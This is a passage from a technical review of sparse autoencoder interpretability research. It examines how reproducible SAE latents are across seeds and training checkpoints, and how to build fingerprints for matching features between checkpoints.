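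If the second head took over, the result of this computation would have become available only at the end of the model, too late for any other layer to use. Tigges and colleagues didn't establish whether one head replaced the other, or by what mechanism. They also tracked the circuit that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A head in layer 4 began copying the right name after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion, but the circuit as a whole kept working in much the same way.

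Other heads keep their roles. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) followed five induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text, in layers 7 and 8 of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model. The model trained for 17,600 steps on one web collection, then for 8,000 steps on another, and the same five heads kept their role throughout. But the two collections are similar, so a switch to code or another language would be a harder test.

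### Changes in how much each layer matters

Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, skipped one layer at a time and counted how often the model's top prediction changed. They tested five models at five checkpoints each, from about 10 per cent of the way through training to the end. The layers with the largest effect mostly stayed the same, but the ranking of layers did change, with a median correlation of 0.91 between neighbouring checkpoints and 0.68 between the first and last.

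Skipping a layer can have a larger effect later in training because the layer's output has grown, even if the rest of the model doesn't rely on it more. In six runs of Pythia-160M, skipping a layer changed 29 per cent of top predictions at step 14,000 and 37 per cent at step 143,000, but the layers' contributions had also grown relative to the residual stream. When Tao and colleagues compared disturbances of equal relative size, the effect on predictions fell slightly. Similarly, ablating a single latent at layer 4 may do more damage later in training only because its activation there has grown.

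In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) replaced a layer's activations with partial reconstructions and measured the effect on predictions in seven models. The effect shifted towards later layers in six models when they chose the parts that best reconstructed the activations. When they chose the parts that best preserved the predictions, it shifted later in four models and earlier in three. Bernas and colleagues state that their profiles don't track individual concepts.

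Estimates of which layer matters most for a piece of information can also vary widely within a finished model. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) used causal tracing, which looks for the layer whose activations do most to restore a correct answer. It placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. A four-layer shift between checkpoints would therefore be weak evidence that a feature had moved, unless the shift held across several wordings.

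To test directly whether the plural-subject feature moves between layers, a researcher could train a probe after every layer at every checkpoint and find the earliest layer where it works on sentences with new nouns. The nouns must be new because a probe can otherwise memorise individual words from their embeddings. The researcher would then remove what that layer writes along the feature's direction and check whether the feature also disappears from the layers above. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, which has 24 layers and 154 checkpoints, this would take 3,696 probes. Training them takes far less compute than training 3,696 dictionaries, but the researcher has to choose the feature in advance.

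## How much of the difference comes from the dictionary

Suppose a researcher trains two SAEs on the same layer of a finished model, changing only the random seed that sets the initial SAE weights. The model is the same in both runs, so any disagreement between the two dictionaries comes from SAE training, not from features drifting, splitting or vanishing. A similar amount of disagreement between dictionaries from two checkpoints would therefore not be evidence that the model had changed.

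### One model, two seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran this test on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and kept only the largest activations for each token, a design known as TopK. All of them trained on the same 8 billion tokens of the Pile in the same order.

The Hungarian algorithm paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the decoder directions and once using the encoder directions. A latent counted as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosines were at least 0.7.

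By this rule, the two dictionaries shared 42 per cent of their latents. In SAEs with 131,000 latents for an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. The Llama experiment used a larger model, a larger dictionary and different text, so we can't tell which of these differences lowered the figure. Within Pythia-160M, though, larger dictionaries shared a smaller percentage of their latents.

Matching each latent to its nearest neighbour left almost the same share unmatched, so the one-to-one rule doesn't explain the result. Adding seeds reduced this share only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight, and the trend suggested that the share would level off above zero.

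Longer training raised the overlap, and allowing more active latents per token lowered it. The overlap was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the earliest layers and the last layer. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found more than 90 per cent of latents shared between seeds, but they used smaller dictionaries and the L1 penalty.

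An unmatched latent can still look like a real feature. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given that description could identify the passages that activated the latent with a score of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. The latent it was paired with in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A researcher who found the first latent at one checkpoint but not at the next might easily report that the model had lost a feature for legal citations.

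Balagansky and colleagues matched features across layers using Gemma SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from the team that trained these SAEs that they all started from the same seed, so some of the similarity between neighbouring layers may come from the shared starting weights.

### Why another figure is 53 per cent

In a blog post, EleutherAI, both researchers' group, reports that 53 per cent of latents are shared. That figure is for Pythia-160M and a dictionary a quarter the size of Llama's, which explains most of the gap between it and the 30 per cent for Llama.

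The paper gives 42 per cent, as Paulo and Belrose's 2025 preprint already did, which is 11 points below the blog's figure for what appears to be the same experiment. The model, layer, dictionary size, amount of training and stated cut-off are all the same, and neither the paper nor the blog explains the difference. Both also report the same average cosines, 0.72 for latents whose two pairings agree and 0.33 for the rest, so the SAEs may be the same and only the counting different. The blog's plots use the average of the encoder and decoder cosines. My guess is that the blog also applied the 0.7 cut-off to that average, which would count more latents as matched than requiring each cosine to pass it. I would use the paper's 42 per cent and be cautious about comparing match rates from different analyses.

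### Massive activations

Researchers often most want to follow the latents with the largest effect on the model's output. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in many models these latents are the least reproducible.

The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, often the first. They are so large that a single direction, the first principal component (PC1), can account for almost all the variance in a layer. In the middle layers of the ten models tested, PC1 accounted for 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance.

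An SAE has to reconstruct this component, and a TopK SAE can do so in many ways. Suppose PC1 is the direction (1, 0, 0) and the activation vector is (120, 0, 0). One latent pointing along PC1 could supply all of it. So could two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), each with an activation of 100:

$$100\,(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0) + 100\,(0.6,\ -0.8,\ 0) = (120,\ 0,\ 0)$$

Another seed might produce (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8), which work just as well. Each of these has a cosine of 0.36 with each vector in the first pair, so neither would match. Delisle and Tan call such latents tiles.

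Tiles also look important when a researcher ablates them one at a time. Removing the first latent leaves (60, −80, 0), which has only half the original PC1 component and a large error perpendicular to PC1, because nothing cancels the second latent's −80. In four models, removing only the part of each top latent that lay outside PC1 did 88 to 100 per cent as much damage as removing the whole latent.

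Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, with 64 active latents per token and usually five seeds per model. They ranked the latents by how much ablating each one raised the model's loss, and counted a latent as shared if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with one in another seed's SAE. They also tested a remedy called bypass, which removes the PC1 component from the activations before training the SAE and adds it back to the reconstruction.

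| Model | Variance along PC1 | All latents shared | Top 50 shared | All, with bypass | Top 50, with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 47% | 5.5% | 44% | 73% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 63% | 6% | 59% | 92% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 48% | 6% | 61% | 99.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78% | 58% | 87% | 62% | 93.5% |

Bypass therefore fixes the top of the ranking but not the dictionary as a whole. Tiles make up only about 1 per cent of latents, and the overall share stayed between 44 and 68 per cent.

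Two remedies take less work and work on an SAE that is already trained. Leaving out every latent whose squared cosine with PC1 was 0.01 or more raised top-50 sharing to between 77.5 and 96 per cent. In GPT-2, ignoring the first token position when ranking the latents raised it from 5.5 to 70 per cent.

The corrected rankings were also more useful for changing the model's output. Delisle and Tan changed the activations of five latents from the top 50 to try to make the model switch between "is" and "are". In Pythia-1.4B, this never worked with the standard ranking, but it worked 32 per cent of the time after they excluded the latents aligned with PC1.

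In one experiment, they trained crosscoders on layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B, comparing step 71,000 with the end of training. Without bypass, crosscoders trained from different seeds shared only 2 to 3 per cent of their 50 most important latents. With bypass, they shared 93 per cent. The results were almost the same when both inputs came from a single checkpoint, so the model's training did not cause the instability.

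A dominant direction can also distort the usual measure of how well an SAE fits. If the SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, and PC1 has a share w of the variance, then

$$\text{total error} \approx (1 - w) \times \text{error outside PC1}$$

The Qwen SAEs explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. If an SAE always missed 20 per cent of the variance outside PC1, and PC1's share of the total variance grew from 50 to 95 per cent between two checkpoints, the reported error would fall from 10 to 1 per cent, even though the SAE represented the other features no better than before.

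### Sensitivity to training data

Two SAEs can also differ because one was trained on more data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million, using the same matching rule as Paulo and Belrose. For a version of TopK on Gemma-2-2B, 2 per cent of latents matched at 5 million tokens, 17 per cent at 25 million and 29 per cent at 50 million. For SAEs with an L1 penalty, the share rose from 28 to 47 per cent over the same range.

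Reconstruction improved much less, because even the smallest runs were already close to the 500-million-token level. A researcher who checks only that two SAEs reconstruct their checkpoints equally well could therefore miss a large difference between their latents.

The cut-off of 0.7 matters because agreement between the encoder and decoder pairings is, on its own, weak evidence of shared meaning. At 5 million tokens, the two pairings already agreed on a partner for 67 per cent of the latents in the TopK version, but the average decoder cosine was only 0.45. In one L1 pair with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, the first latent responded to medical terms and the second to mathematics and code.

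Two of the three example pairs in the paper have the same index in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely unless the runs had started from the same random weights, so different seeds probably didn't cause the low match rates. But Ghosh and colleagues don't report how well two 500-million-token SAEs with different seeds match, so it is hard to say how far 29 per cent is from the best possible result.

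These findings matter for any series of checkpoints whose SAEs had different amounts of training. Xu and colleagues' series is an example, because each SAE continues the training of the previous one.

The SAE's training text also matters. If it contains no computer code, training won't push the SAE to devote latents to code, even if the model has many features for it. Changing the text between checkpoints could therefore make the model appear to gain or lose features.

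### The seed baseline

The remedy is to measure how much two dictionaries differ when the model is the same. The seed baseline is the share of latents that match between two dictionaries trained on the same checkpoint from different random starts. Suppose this baseline is 45 per cent, and 40 per cent of latents match between that checkpoint and a later one.

| | Matched | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|
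| Two seeds, one checkpoint | 45% | 55% |
| Two checkpoints | 40% | 60% |
| Difference | 5 points | 5 points |

Even if nothing had changed, 55 per cent of the features would have failed to match, so only 5 points of the 60 per cent that failed to match between checkpoints can be attributed to the model. Without the first row, a researcher might report that all 60 per cent had changed. The match rate between checkpoints is 40/45, or 89 per cent, of what an unchanged model would give. This implies that about 11 per cent of features changed, if the rate of change is the same for features the SAE recovers reliably and those it does not.

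Even the 5-point difference may be noise. If the baseline ranges from 41 to 49 per cent across pairs of seeds, a result of 40 per cent is barely outside that range. Training three SAEs at each checkpoint gives three pairs within each checkpoint and nine between the two checkpoints, which is enough for a rough estimate of the spread.

The two checkpoints can also have different baselines. Suppose that each dictionary has F latents and recovers feature i with probability pᵢ at the first checkpoint and qᵢ at the second, independently from run to run. The expected match rate between checkpoints then has an upper limit:

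$$\frac{1}{F}\sum_i p_i q_i \;\le\; \sqrt{\Big(\frac{1}{F}\sum_i p_i^2\Big)\Big(\frac{1}{F}\sum_i q_i^2\Big)}$$

The limit is the square root of the product of the two seed baselines. With baselines of 45 and 60 per cent, it is √(0.45 × 0.60), or 52 per cent, so a match rate of 40 per cent would be 12 points short. But some of that shortfall could come from the SAE recovering different features at the two checkpoints, even if the model has all of them at both.

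Borrowing a baseline from another paper doesn't work. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and found that a latent reappeared in another run about 75 per cent of the time. Delisle and Tan found 47 per cent on a neighbouring layer of GPT-2, with the same cut-off and number of active latents. Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionaries were five times as large, which should have lowered their figure if Paulo and Belrose's result carried over. Other differences in training must have outweighed the effect of size.

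The baseline also has to come from the same kind of latent. In Pythia-1.4B, 94 per cent of the 50 most important latents fail to match between seeds, so finding that 90 per cent of them had vanished between checkpoints would not show that the model had changed. The overall baseline of 63 per cent would hide this. The starting weights have to be comparable as well. If the SAEs for two checkpoints share a seed, or one inherits its weights from the other, the baseline match rate from independent seeds will be too low and the model will look more stable than it is.

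With enough seeds, a researcher can also test a single feature. If a plural-noun latent appears in nine of ten dictionaries at step 1,000 and in none of ten at step 143,000, the difference is very unlikely to come from the random start. But the later model may still represent the feature in a different direction, or the dictionaries may split it among several latents.

### What the baseline can't correct

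A seed baseline measures only the differences that random initialization causes. Suppose absorption narrows the plural latent in every SAE at the later checkpoint. SAEs trained from different seeds would still match each other well at both checkpoints, so the baseline would be high. The match between checkpoints would be poor, even though the model's plural feature had not changed. A rotation of the whole activation space between checkpoints would have the same effect on any match based on directions.

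The training text can also bias every seed in the same way. The forum post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* raises the concern that an SAE may find a feature because the concept is common in the text, not because the model uses it. Such a latent could recur in every seed and at every checkpoint. Heap and colleagues, cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, found that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights can produce latents with plausible descriptions. An SAE trained on step 0 is therefore a useful control. If a latent already appears there, its later stability shows little about what the model learned.

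### Is there a correct set of features to find?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses. On this view, two dictionaries that disagree may both be acceptable, and a better tool would not settle which is right. Alternatively, a correct list may exist that current SAEs recover badly.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as the amount of data grows, an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data converges to the same latents as one trained on all of it, under four conditions. The SAEs must have the same objective, there must be enough data for the measured loss to approximate the true loss, training must reach the best solution, and all the best solutions must have the same latents apart from their order. If the SAEs learn different latents, at least one condition fails, but the theorem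 doesn't identify which. Paulo and Belrose attribute such differences to the many local optima of the SAE loss. Training that ends in a local optimum short of the best solution violates the third condition, even if there is a single best dictionary.

Some of the disagreement does come from the tool. Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to the TopK SAEs for Pythia-1.4B and compared two seeds:

| Weight of the L1 penalty | All latents shared | Active latents per token | Error outside PC1 |
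|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% | 64 | 22.8% |
| 1 | 79.4% | 62 | 23.4% |
| 10 | 92.8% | 8 | 53.5% |

The first 17 points of extra agreement involved almost no trade-off. After that, the dictionaries agreed more only because they represented much less. Agreement doesn't show that a dictionary is correct, because the L1 penalty also favours absorption and could produce the same mistake in every seed.

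Gerasimov and colleagues give evidence for a middle position. In their GPT-2 dictionaries, most latents recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few were in between. Masking the stable latents harmed reconstruction and prediction far more than masking four times as many unstable ones, which were typically active on word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. This is consistent with Delisle and Tan, who found that more important latents were slightly more reproducible across whole dictionaries, and found the reverse only near the top of the ranking.

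Together, the unstable latents covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise. For example, one SAE might represent a three-dimensional region with latents along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another might use (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets span the same space, but no latent in one has a cosine above 0.67 with any latent in the other, so none match at a cut-off of 0.7. If neither set fits the activations in that region better, more data and better training will not make SAEs with different seeds learn the same latents. A researcher could still test whether the region persists from one checkpoint to the next, but not whether any one of those latents does.

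## Building a fingerprint for a feature

Because indices are arbitrary and directions rotate during training, a researcher who wants to find the plural-noun feature again at a later checkpoint needs a record of how its latent behaves, called a fingerprint. The term is not yet standard for features. Most papers use "activation pattern", "signature" or "profile", and Kutomanov uses "signature" and "fingerprint" for the same list of numbers.

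"Model fingerprinting" usually means identifying a whole model. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as recognising a model by properties it already has, such as its weights, its internal representations or its answers to chosen prompts, whereas watermarking relies on a deliberately added signal. Fingerprints for models and for features both have to avoid false matches without missing true ones. A feature's fingerprint should still identify it after the rest of the model changes, just as a model's fingerprint should still identify it after fine-tuning.

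### Activations on a fixed reference set

The basic fingerprint of a latent is the list of its activations at every token position in the reference set, normalised so that its overall level and strength don't matter. If a_s is the activation at position s and ā is the average over all positions, the entries are

$$\phi_s = \frac{a_s - \bar{a}}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

The dot product of two fingerprints is the correlation between the two latents' activations. Stecher and colleagues used this correlation to link latents across Pythia's checkpoints.

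For example, a reference set might contain four tokens: "keys", "dogs", "Paris" and "the". A plural latent with activations (2, 2, 0, 0) has the fingerprint (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5). A latent with activations (0, 3, 0, 0), which responds only to "dogs", has the fingerprint (−0.29, 0.87, −0.29, −0.29). The correlation between them is 0.58.

That correlation is high for a latent that has lost half of the plural latent's tokens. The correlation between two latents is about √k when the narrower one covers a share k of the broader one's tokens, provided both are rarely active and their activations don't vary much in strength. A correlation of 0.5 can therefore mean that the later latent responds to only a quarter of the earlier one's tokens.

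Three changes don't affect the basic fingerprint. The first is renumbering the features, which has no effect because the fingerprint doesn't contain the index. Gerasimov and colleagues point out that two training runs could produce the same dictionary with different indices.

The second is rescaling. In an SAE with a ReLU, one can multiply a latent's encoder by a positive factor and divide its decoder by the same factor without changing the reconstruction, as in SAE Match's parameter folding. This changes the size of the latent's activations, but the normalisation removes the difference. In a TopK SAE, the same rescaling can change the reconstruction, because enlarging one latent's activations can push another out of the top 32. Fixing the length of every decoder direction avoids the problem.

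The third is a rotation of the whole activation space, provided that the dictionary rotates with it. If the encoder rotates with the activations, as the model's own reading matrices do, every latent keeps its activations even though its decoder direction has changed. The rotated dictionary also has the same loss on the rotated activations. But a newly trained SAE could learn a different dictionary, so a comparison of fingerprints also needs a seed baseline.

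The fingerprint does change when the dictionary starts to represent the same feature differently. If a new "dogs" latent absorbs that word, the plural latent's activations become (2, 0, 0, 0), and its correlation with its old fingerprint falls to 0.58. The normalisation also hides changes in strength. A feature that fades to a tenth of its strength keeps the same fingerprint, so researchers should record the average size of the latent's contribution separately.

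### Features that fire together

Suppose a model has two features that are active on every plural subject. One makes "are" more likely, and the other makes "they" more likely later in the sentence. If their activations are always in proportion, their fingerprints are identical. A longer reference set would help only if it contained text where one feature is active without the other. Otherwise, a researcher has to compare the features' effects on the model's predictions to tell them apart.

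The fingerprint that takes the least compute to build is the set of dot products between the latent's decoder direction and each token's vector in the unembedding matrix. Each dot product measures how much the latent directly raises or lowers that token's score. These numbers stay the same if the whole space rotates, because the unembedding matrix rotates too. They are also easy to compare across checkpoints of a run, since the vocabulary doesn't change. But they leave out everything that later layers do with the latent, which may be most of its effect if it is early in the model. They can also change when only the unembedding matrix has changed.

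Ablation includes the work of the later layers. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether latents with similar directions also have similar effects when removed. The study used two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, in three settings that differed in model, layer or dictionary size. For each setting, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds and paired their latents by decoder direction. Li then removed a latent and, in a separate run, its partner, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output, δ and δ′, on the same images:

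$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}$$

A pair passed if this error was at most 0.25, meaning the two changes differed by no more than half the size of the first. Between 12 and 70 per cent of pairs passed, depending on the setting. No pair passed when Li shuffled the partners or used an SAE with random decoder directions. Matching by direction therefore finds many latents with the same effect, but a match is far from enough to guarantee the same effect.

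Li also found that one can predict most results without running the later layers, by comparing what the two latents add at their own layer. With decoder directions of length one, the error at that layer is

$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

where c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the two lists of activations, and r is the ratio of the lists' lengths. Two latents with identical directions and equal strength, but with ρ at 0.85, have an error of 0.30 and fail. A pair with c and ρ both at 0.95 has an error of 0.20 and passes. A rule based on this formula was wrong for at most 1.3 per cent of pairs, compared with 3.4 per cent for a rule based on encoder and decoder directions. Li devised the formula's rule after seeing the results, but it also did better on a second sample of latents from the same SAEs.

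The SAEs in each comparison came from the same layer of the same model. Between checkpoints, a rotation would lower c and raise the error even if the latent's effect had not changed. Comparing the change in a language model's output probabilities avoids this problem, because each probability corresponds to the same token at every checkpoint.

Li's study also suggests two simple checks for any matching method. The first is to renumber and rescale a dictionary's latents and confirm that the method matches each one to its original. The second is to give each latent another latent's encoder weights but keep its decoder direction. Each altered latent then has the same decoder direction as its original but responds to different inputs, and no such pair passed Li's output test.

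### Comparing the ingredients

Researchers often identify a latent by the passages where it is most active. These are easy to read, but they can be a small part of what the latent does. If it is active at 1,000 positions, the top 20 are only 2 per cent. Small changes in activation between checkpoints can also replace much of the top 20 while the correlation between the latent's activations across all positions stays close to 1.

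A written description is easier still to compare, and it doesn't depend on the model's coordinates. But several latents may share the description "plural nouns", and a different sample of inputs may produce a different description. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) measure this instability by resampling the inputs 100 times and relabelling the neuron each time. They collect the labels, most frequent first, until the set accounts for at least 95 of the runs. On neurons in an image model, a labelling method that uses the location of objects in the image gave fairly stable and concrete labels, while a second method gave more varied and abstract ones, such as "fostering".

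A researcher can also describe a latent by the activation vectors on which it is active, weighting each vector by how active the latent is on it. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) cites earlier work that compares two latents by how much change it would take to turn one such weighted collection into the other. This description keeps more information than a list of activations, but a rotation between checkpoints would change it, so the researcher would have to align the checkpoints first.

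| Ingredient | What it ignores | Cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations on the reference set | The latent's effect on the output | One pass of the text through each checkpoint, for all latents | Features fire together, or the text doesn't contain the feature |
| Strongest contexts | Weaker activations | The same pass, preferably over more text | Absorption leaves gaps lower down the list, or the ranking shifts |
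| Direct effect on token scores | The inputs, and the work of later layers | One matrix multiplication, without any text | The latent is in an early layer, or the unembedding matrix changes |
| Effect of ablation | Which property of the input activates the latent | Extra runs for every latent | The effect is too small to measure, or other latents compensate |
| Written description | Strength and fine distinctions | A language model has to describe each latent | Several latents share a description, or the label is vague |

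Ablating latents takes far more compute than recording their activations. Stecher and colleagues' dictionaries have 32 active latents at each of 20,000 positions, so one pass records 640,000 activations in each layer. Ablating each of these separately would take 640,000 more runs, although removing a latent from a whole passage at once would take fewer. It makes sense to use activations to find a few candidates, then use ablation to choose among them.

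### Choosing the reference set

A fingerprint can only describe a feature that appears in the reference set. If a feature is active on a share p of tokens, and the reference set has N independent tokens, the chance that it is never active is

$$(1 - p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

A feature that is active once in 100,000 tokens therefore has about a 61 per cent chance of never firing in 50,000.

| Feature is active once in | Never active in 20,000 tokens | In 50,000 | In 1 million |
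|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 14% | 0.7% | almost 0% |
| 100,000 tokens | 82% | 61% | 0.005% |
| 1 million tokens | 98% | 95% | 37% |

These figures are optimistic because tokens in real text aren't independent. A feature for chess openings may fire ten times in an article about chess and nowhere else. If it fires in bursts of ten, with the same average rate of one in 100,000 tokens, its chance of never firing in 50,000 tokens rises from 61 to 95 per cent. Short passages from many documents are therefore better than long passages from a few.

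One activation isn't enough either. Suppose an early latent is active on a single token in the reference set. With a TopK dictionary, 32 latents at the later checkpoint will also be active on that token. Any of them that is active nowhere else will have a correlation of 1 with the early latent, even though one shared token is weak evidence that the two represent the same feature.

Stecher and colleagues avoided such matches by counting a latent as alive only if it was active on at least 0.5 per cent of positions, or 100 of their 20,000. In the smaller model, 32 of 49,152 latents are active at each position, so the average latent is active on only 13 of the 20,000 positions. At most 6,400 latents, 13 per cent of the dictionary, could meet the requirement at any one checkpoint. The study's findings on how features form and disappear are therefore about common features, and its finding that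 broader features survive longer may not hold for rare ones.

The number of inputs also limits how precisely a researcher can measure similarity. Yan and colleagues show that for common measures the error is proportional to one over the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as much data. For some measures, the relevant sample is much smaller than the reference set. Recall, for example, is how often the neuron is active on inputs that contain a given concept. If the concept appears in 0.1 per cent of 20,000 inputs, only about 20 inputs count towards recall.

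In simulations with a concept this rare, recall was much less precise than the Jaccard index, which is the number of inputs where both the neuron and the concept are active divided by the number where at least one is. Accuracy, the share of inputs on which the two agree, converged fastest, but it is of little use for recognising a rare feature because a latent that is never active would agree with this concept on 99.9 per cent of inputs.

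Kutomanov calculates that a reference set needs about 2 million inputs. The aim is to estimate how often each of 2,048 neurons is active, with every estimate within 5 percentage points of the true value at 99 per cent confidence. This is far more than necessary. The calculation uses a bound for every possible neuron with 512 inputs, but the 2,048 neurons already exist before anyone draws the sample. The simpler bound that Yan and colleagues use for accuracy gives

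$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2 \times 2048 / 0.01)}{2 \times 0.05^2} \approx 2{,}600$$

For a rare latent, though, an estimate with an error of 5 percentage points is useless. Estimating an activation rate of one in 100,000 tokens with a standard error of a tenth of that rate requires about 100 activations, and so about 10 million tokens.

Adding passages about particular subjects is a more efficient way to include rare features, but it changes the correlations between latents. By the √k rule, a plural latent and a plural-animal latent have a correlation of about 0.89 if 80 per cent of the plural nouns in the reference set refer to animals, but about 0.22 if only 5 per cent do, even though the latents are the same. Researchers therefore need to state the reference set's composition and run every checkpoint on the same set. Choosing passages that activate the final model's latents would also favour features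 that survived over features that disappeared.

### Signatures from activation regions

Kutomanov's signature records only whether a neuron is active at each sample point, with a 1 if it is and a 0 if it isn't. A ReLU neuron is active on one side of a boundary in its input space, and rescaling its weights doesn't move that boundary, so the signature stays the same. Kutomanov compares two signatures with the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the Jaccard index.

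MinHash compresses long signatures. It puts the sample points in a random order and records the first one at which each neuron is active. The chance that two neurons have the same first point equals their Jaccard index. With 512 random orders, the fraction in which the two first points match estimates the index with a standard error of at most 0.022.

Kutomanov tested the method, using a sample of 16,000 points, on two small networks that learned to tell whether a point lies inside an ellipse. Each network had 32 hidden neurons and was about 99 per cent accurate. After the best one-to-one pairing, the average distance between partners was 0.17 with MinHash and 0.16 with the full signatures, and 28 of the 32 neurons had the same partner either way. No neuron had the same index as its partner. Most pairs were close, but the worst two had distances of 0.83 and 0.76.

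An average of 0.17 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Two unrelated neurons that are each active on half the points would have a Jaccard distance of about 0.67, but if each were active on 80 per cent of the points, the distance would be only 0.33. SAE latents suit the method better because they are rarely active. Two unrelated latents that are each active on one token in 1,000 would have a distance of 0.9995, so even a modest overlap would be informative.

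On-off signatures also miss partial absorption, because a general latent still counts as on when a specific latent has taken over most of its activity. Comparing checkpoints requires another change, because Kutomanov's sample consists of inputs to the layer, and in a deeper layer these inputs change as the earlier layers train. The researcher would have to run the same text through every checkpoint and let each one compute its own activations.

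### Cross-prompt activation signatures

A few well-chosen prompts can sometimes reveal more about a feature than a long sample of text. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) studies latents that help Gemma-2-2B complete prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The latents come from a cross-layer transcoder, a dictionary that imitates the model's MLPs. For each prompt, another language model writes four or five variants with the same concepts and similar wording.

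For each latent, the method finds the token that activates it most in each variant and condenses the results into seven numbers. These include the share of variants that have the same top token, the number of different top tokens, and the share of top tokens that are function words such as "is" and "the".

One latent in layer 20 shows why the variants matter. In the Dallas prompt it was active on "is", so it looked like a detector for that word. In the variants it was also active on "the" and "as", most strongly on a "the" just before "capital". Birardi and Paulo concluded that it makes the model more likely to say "capital". Their signature captures this effect using only activations, so it can sometimes separate features that fire together on a single prompt.

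Fixed rules then give each latent a role, such as detecting a word or promoting one, and latents with the same role and word form a group. To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo weakened those for one US state and strengthened those for another, then checked whether the answer changed to the second state's capital. It did for 72.8 per cent of 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7 per cent when they used the same number of random latents in each layer. For three other kinds of fact, the groups succeeded on 18.9 to 77.8 per cent of pairs, and random latents on at most 7.6 per cent. In a separate test with Dallas as the target, the groups worked for 40 of 49 states, and handmade groups worked for 38.

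This is good evidence that the groups have the effects their labels suggest, at least for short factual prompts in one model. But Birardi and Paulo adjusted the rules on pilot examples and didn't test how much the results depend on the cut-offs. The signature is also too coarse to identify a single latent. For the Dallas prompt, 458 latents fell into only eight groups. Between checkpoints, it would work better for checking whether the model still has latents that promote "capital" than whether it still has a particular one. That could be useful when a dictionary splits a latent, since the parts might stay in the same group.

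### Calibrated concept profiles

Unlike the other two constructions, the calibrated concept profile has been used across training. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) describes the method behind his study of neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, published in November 2026. A latent's basic fingerprint has one number for each input, whereas the profile of a concept, such as the "for" loop, has one number for each of the model's 147,456 MLP neurons.

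To make the prompts, Wilam counted how often names, nesting levels and neighbouring statements occur in 253,398 public Python files, then generated code at those rates. Set A contains the concept in its normal role, set B contains the same token in another role, and set C is ordinary code. Set C gives each neuron's usual average μ and spread σ at each kind of position. An activation x then becomes

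$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

and the neuron's entry in the profile is its average z on set A minus its average z on set B. An entry of 2 means that the neuron responds to the role by two of its usual spreads more than it responds to the token alone.

Wilam drew the prompts twice, with new names and surroundings, to see how much the profile changes by chance. The distance between two profiles is √(2(1 − cos)). Profiles from the two draws had a median cosine of 0.986, so their typical distance is 0.17, which serves as the unit of noise. If a concept's profiles at two checkpoints had a cosine of 0.86, they would be 0.53 apart, or about three units.

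Nine checks test what conclusions the profile can support. Two must succeed before anyone uses it. One shuffles the labels of sets A and B, and the other compares two halves of the same set. For the 31 concepts tested, the real profiles were typically more than ten times as large as nearly all the chance profiles from these two checks. The other checks show the profile's limits. For example, reweighting the prompts to a different mix of code moved the typical profile by 2.3 units, more than twice as much as drawing new prompts did. This is direct evidence that a fingerprint depends on the composition of its reference set.

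Wilam computed profiles for 35 checkpoints from pretraining, 24 from a later training stage and two untrained copies of the model. The profiles from the two draws had a cosine of at least 0.98 on the trained checkpoints and 0.71 on the untrained copies, so a fairly repeatable profile alone doesn't show that the model has learned the concept. However, the untrained responses were only about an eleventh to an eighth as large as the trained ones.

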